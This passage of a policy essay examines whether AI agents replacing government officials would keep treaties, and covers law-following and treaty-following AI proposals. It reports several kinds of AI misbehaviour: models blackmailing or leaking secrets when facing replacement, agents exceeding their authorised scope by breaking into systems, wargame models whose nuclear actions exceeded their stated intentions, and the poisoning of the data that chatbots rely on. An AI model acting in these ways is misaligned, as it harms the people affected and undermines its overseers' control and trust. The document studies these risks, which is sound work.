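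Maas and Olasunkanmi explain why an AI agent might help a government break a treaty when a human official would refuse. Many officials object morally to some of the things treaties forbid. They may leak a secret breach to the press, and they may fear foreign sanctions, prosecution, or a ruined career under the next government. An agent built only for loyalty would have no such objections or fears to make it refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which people who delegated a task tended to cheat more, and machine agents carried out requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

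Replacing officials with AI would therefore remove even the domestic pressures that a lead over other states leaves in place.

Automation can also leave no time to object. Rozenshtein imagines an American military system that detects a foreign probe of the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. Within three minutes, it has attacked the other country's military networks and destabilised its power grid. A human officer learns of this a minute later, and the president at breakfast. Whether the attack was lawful self-defence is a serious legal question, but no lawyer would have considered it beforehand unless one had done so when the system's instructions were written.

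How much a state would lose by replacing its officials depends on how often they refuse unlawful orders now, and their record is mixed. In the surveillance dispute of 2004, officials' threats to resign changed the president's policy. But human crews carried out the boat strikes of 2025 and 2026, and human lawyers approved them. A government that automated its officials' work would therefore lose an unreliable check.

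### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers might be able to build the refusal into the AI. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They want obedience to law to be one of an agent's basic drives, so that it can handle situations its designers did not foresee. They call a loyal agent that ignores the law an "AI henchman".

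The proposal for law-following AI matters most where agents exercise government power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before giving agents this power, a government should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. The agents would have legal duties without a person's full set of rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, treats this idea as the proposal's central innovation. Rozenshtein lists law-following AI among his possible remedies but notes that developers must still work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

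Whether an AI agent helps a state keep international law depends largely on which law the agent follows. The American statute on chemical inspections gives the president a general national-security exception that the Chemical Weapons Convention lacks. An agent that followed only American law could help the president turn inspectors away. To prevent that, the agent would have to follow the treaty itself.

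### How an agent would follow a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose *treaty-following AI*, which would carry out a government's instructions except those that would breach a treaty the government had designated. Their proposal is mainly for new treaties about advanced AI, but the chemical inspections can illustrate how it would work. Suppose a minister tells an agent to cancel the visas of inspectors due next week.

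1. The agent notices that the order may conflict with a treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out what the provision could plausibly mean.
3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the parties have set up.
4. It estimates how likely the order is to breach the treaty and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty allows.
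5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative, such as covering confidential equipment during the visit.

The agent could interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules of international law, starting from the usual meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It would also have to consider how the parties had since applied the treaty. Alternatively, the parties could write special rules of interpretation and let a tribunal settle hard cases, including hypothetical ones, so that the agents had rulings to follow before a dispute arose.

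Neither method guarantees a neutral reading. Government lawyers often choose the defensible interpretation that best suits their side, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to want their agents to do the same. Over many decisions, an AI-dominant state's agents could drift towards readings that suit it, much as the Pentagon's secret rules on missile defence tests did in the 1980s.

A full legal analysis of every action would also use too much computing power. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could learn to sense when a question needs careful study and reuse the reasoning of earlier agents in similar cases. Something like the Chayeses' efficiency argument would then apply again, because the agents would save effort by following an established answer.

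Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the treaty as a technical limit on which goals an agent may accept, so the agent would not need to respect the law or fear punishment. It checks whether an action is lawful, not what would happen to its government if somebody found the action unlawful. A larger gain from the breach would not change the answer, so the agent would behave like someone with what Raz called an exclusionary reason. If such an agent worked as intended, its behaviour would not change when other states lost the power to punish.

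### Sovereignty in model specifications

Developers already write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Writing respect for sovereignty into these documents is, according to Patell and Guest, one of the measures the United States could start on without a major technical breakthrough. A document might, for example, require a model to refuse to help plan the conquest of another country.

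A company's rule could matter to foreign governments because they do not always distinguish American companies from the American state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. The Pentagon has also given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million.

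But a company can rewrite its specification, and a government could order a version of the model without the rule. Patell and Guest distinguish signals of good intentions from *foreclosure guarantees*, which make an act very difficult or impossible. A specification that the state can change is only a signal, so it does little about the power-shift problem. It might still be enough for rivals who doubt that an overwhelming lead is possible, or who expect it to be temporary, because they need less reassurance. The rule would also cover only a small part of international law, since a model could respect every country's right to exist and still help to shut out the chemical inspectors.

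### How current models behave under pressure

Tests of AI models give reason to doubt that they would reliably keep to a rule when the stakes were high. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

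| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Its two cases of all-out war happened because the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

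The gap between announcements and actions is better evidence about rule-keeping. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but exceeded them 70 percent of the time at the middle levels, where the use of nuclear weapons began. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it described a large nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets", which echoes the laws of war.

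Payne was testing strategy and did not ask the models to keep a treaty. Their announcements were not promises, and they were playing leaders he had described to them, including one described as a risk-taker. The scenarios also changed along with the deadlines, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The games are therefore weak evidence that an AI agent would break a treaty, but better evidence that a model that shows restraint in one setting may not show it in another. A government would therefore have to test a treaty-following agent in crises as well as in routine work.

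These percentages describe only the versions Payne used, and all three companies have since released newer models. Some tendencies may persist across versions, because he saw similar playing styles in an earlier tournament with the previous generation of the same companies' models, in which Google's played ruthlessly and OpenAI's cooperatively.

Knowing the law is also different from keeping it. In a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and gave little weight to whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which made it more like law students than professional judges. Later models have overtaken GPT-4o, released in 2024, in legal reasoning. But the experiment tested how a model judged someone else's conduct, so a better score would not show that the model would limit its own conduct.

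Tests of agents' own conduct are more worrying. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which leading models turned to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or their employer's goals changed, often despite direct orders not to. The problem persists in newer models. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems.

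### Who could change the agents

Even a fully reliable agent follows only the treaty that its government gives it. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how such treaties should handle withdrawal. If an AI-dominant state could leave on a few months' notice, its agents would presumably stop refusing orders that the treaty prohibited once the notice period ended. Treaty-following AI would then prevent violations but not withdrawal, much like the domestic institutions that defended the ABM Treaty.

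The state could also keep the treaty and bypass the agents. It might retrain them, send the forbidden task to a private company, or run unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre. It could also corrupt the evidence they use to interpret the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of pro-Russian websites that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. An AI-dominant state could produce far more false material about how countries had applied a treaty, which could mislead its agents unless they accepted only authenticated records.

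Other governments could detect some of this if they could inspect the AI. They might check that the model running in a data centre matched the version the parties had approved, or have an independent system audit samples of its legal reasoning. But an AI-dominant state could shut out these inspectors as easily as chemical weapons inspectors.

Maas and Olasunkanmi's main reason for a state to adopt treaty-following agents is that they would make its promises more believable and allow agreements it could not otherwise get. Once dominant, the state would have less need for others to believe its promises, so the reasons to keep the agents would have to come from inside the country. A president might not want AI systems that could break a treaty, and perhaps start a war, on their own initiative. Legislators and judges might want systems that refuse illegal orders because they fear what a president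 could do with obedient agents.

These domestic reasons favour AI agents that follow domestic law more than agents that follow treaties. Agents that refused to help with a coup would protect the legislature, while insisting on foreign inspections would mainly protect foreigners. Legislators could easily keep the rule against coups and remove the requirement to follow the treaty.

A state could make its agents' treaty rules harder to delete by requiring, before it became dominant, that the legislature and a court consent to any change. Officials could then still object where it mattered most. Maas and Olasunkanmi also ask whether treaty-following agents could ensure that the next generation of AI followed the treaty too. They note that this might require giving the agents more access and authority than most governments would accept, and that doing so would be dangerous if the agents turned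 out to have goals of their own.

AI agents also lack the slow turnover that protects routines among human officials. A government replaces its officials over decades, and those who remain can teach newcomers why the inspectors come. But it could replace all its AI agents overnight with versions that had never refused an order.
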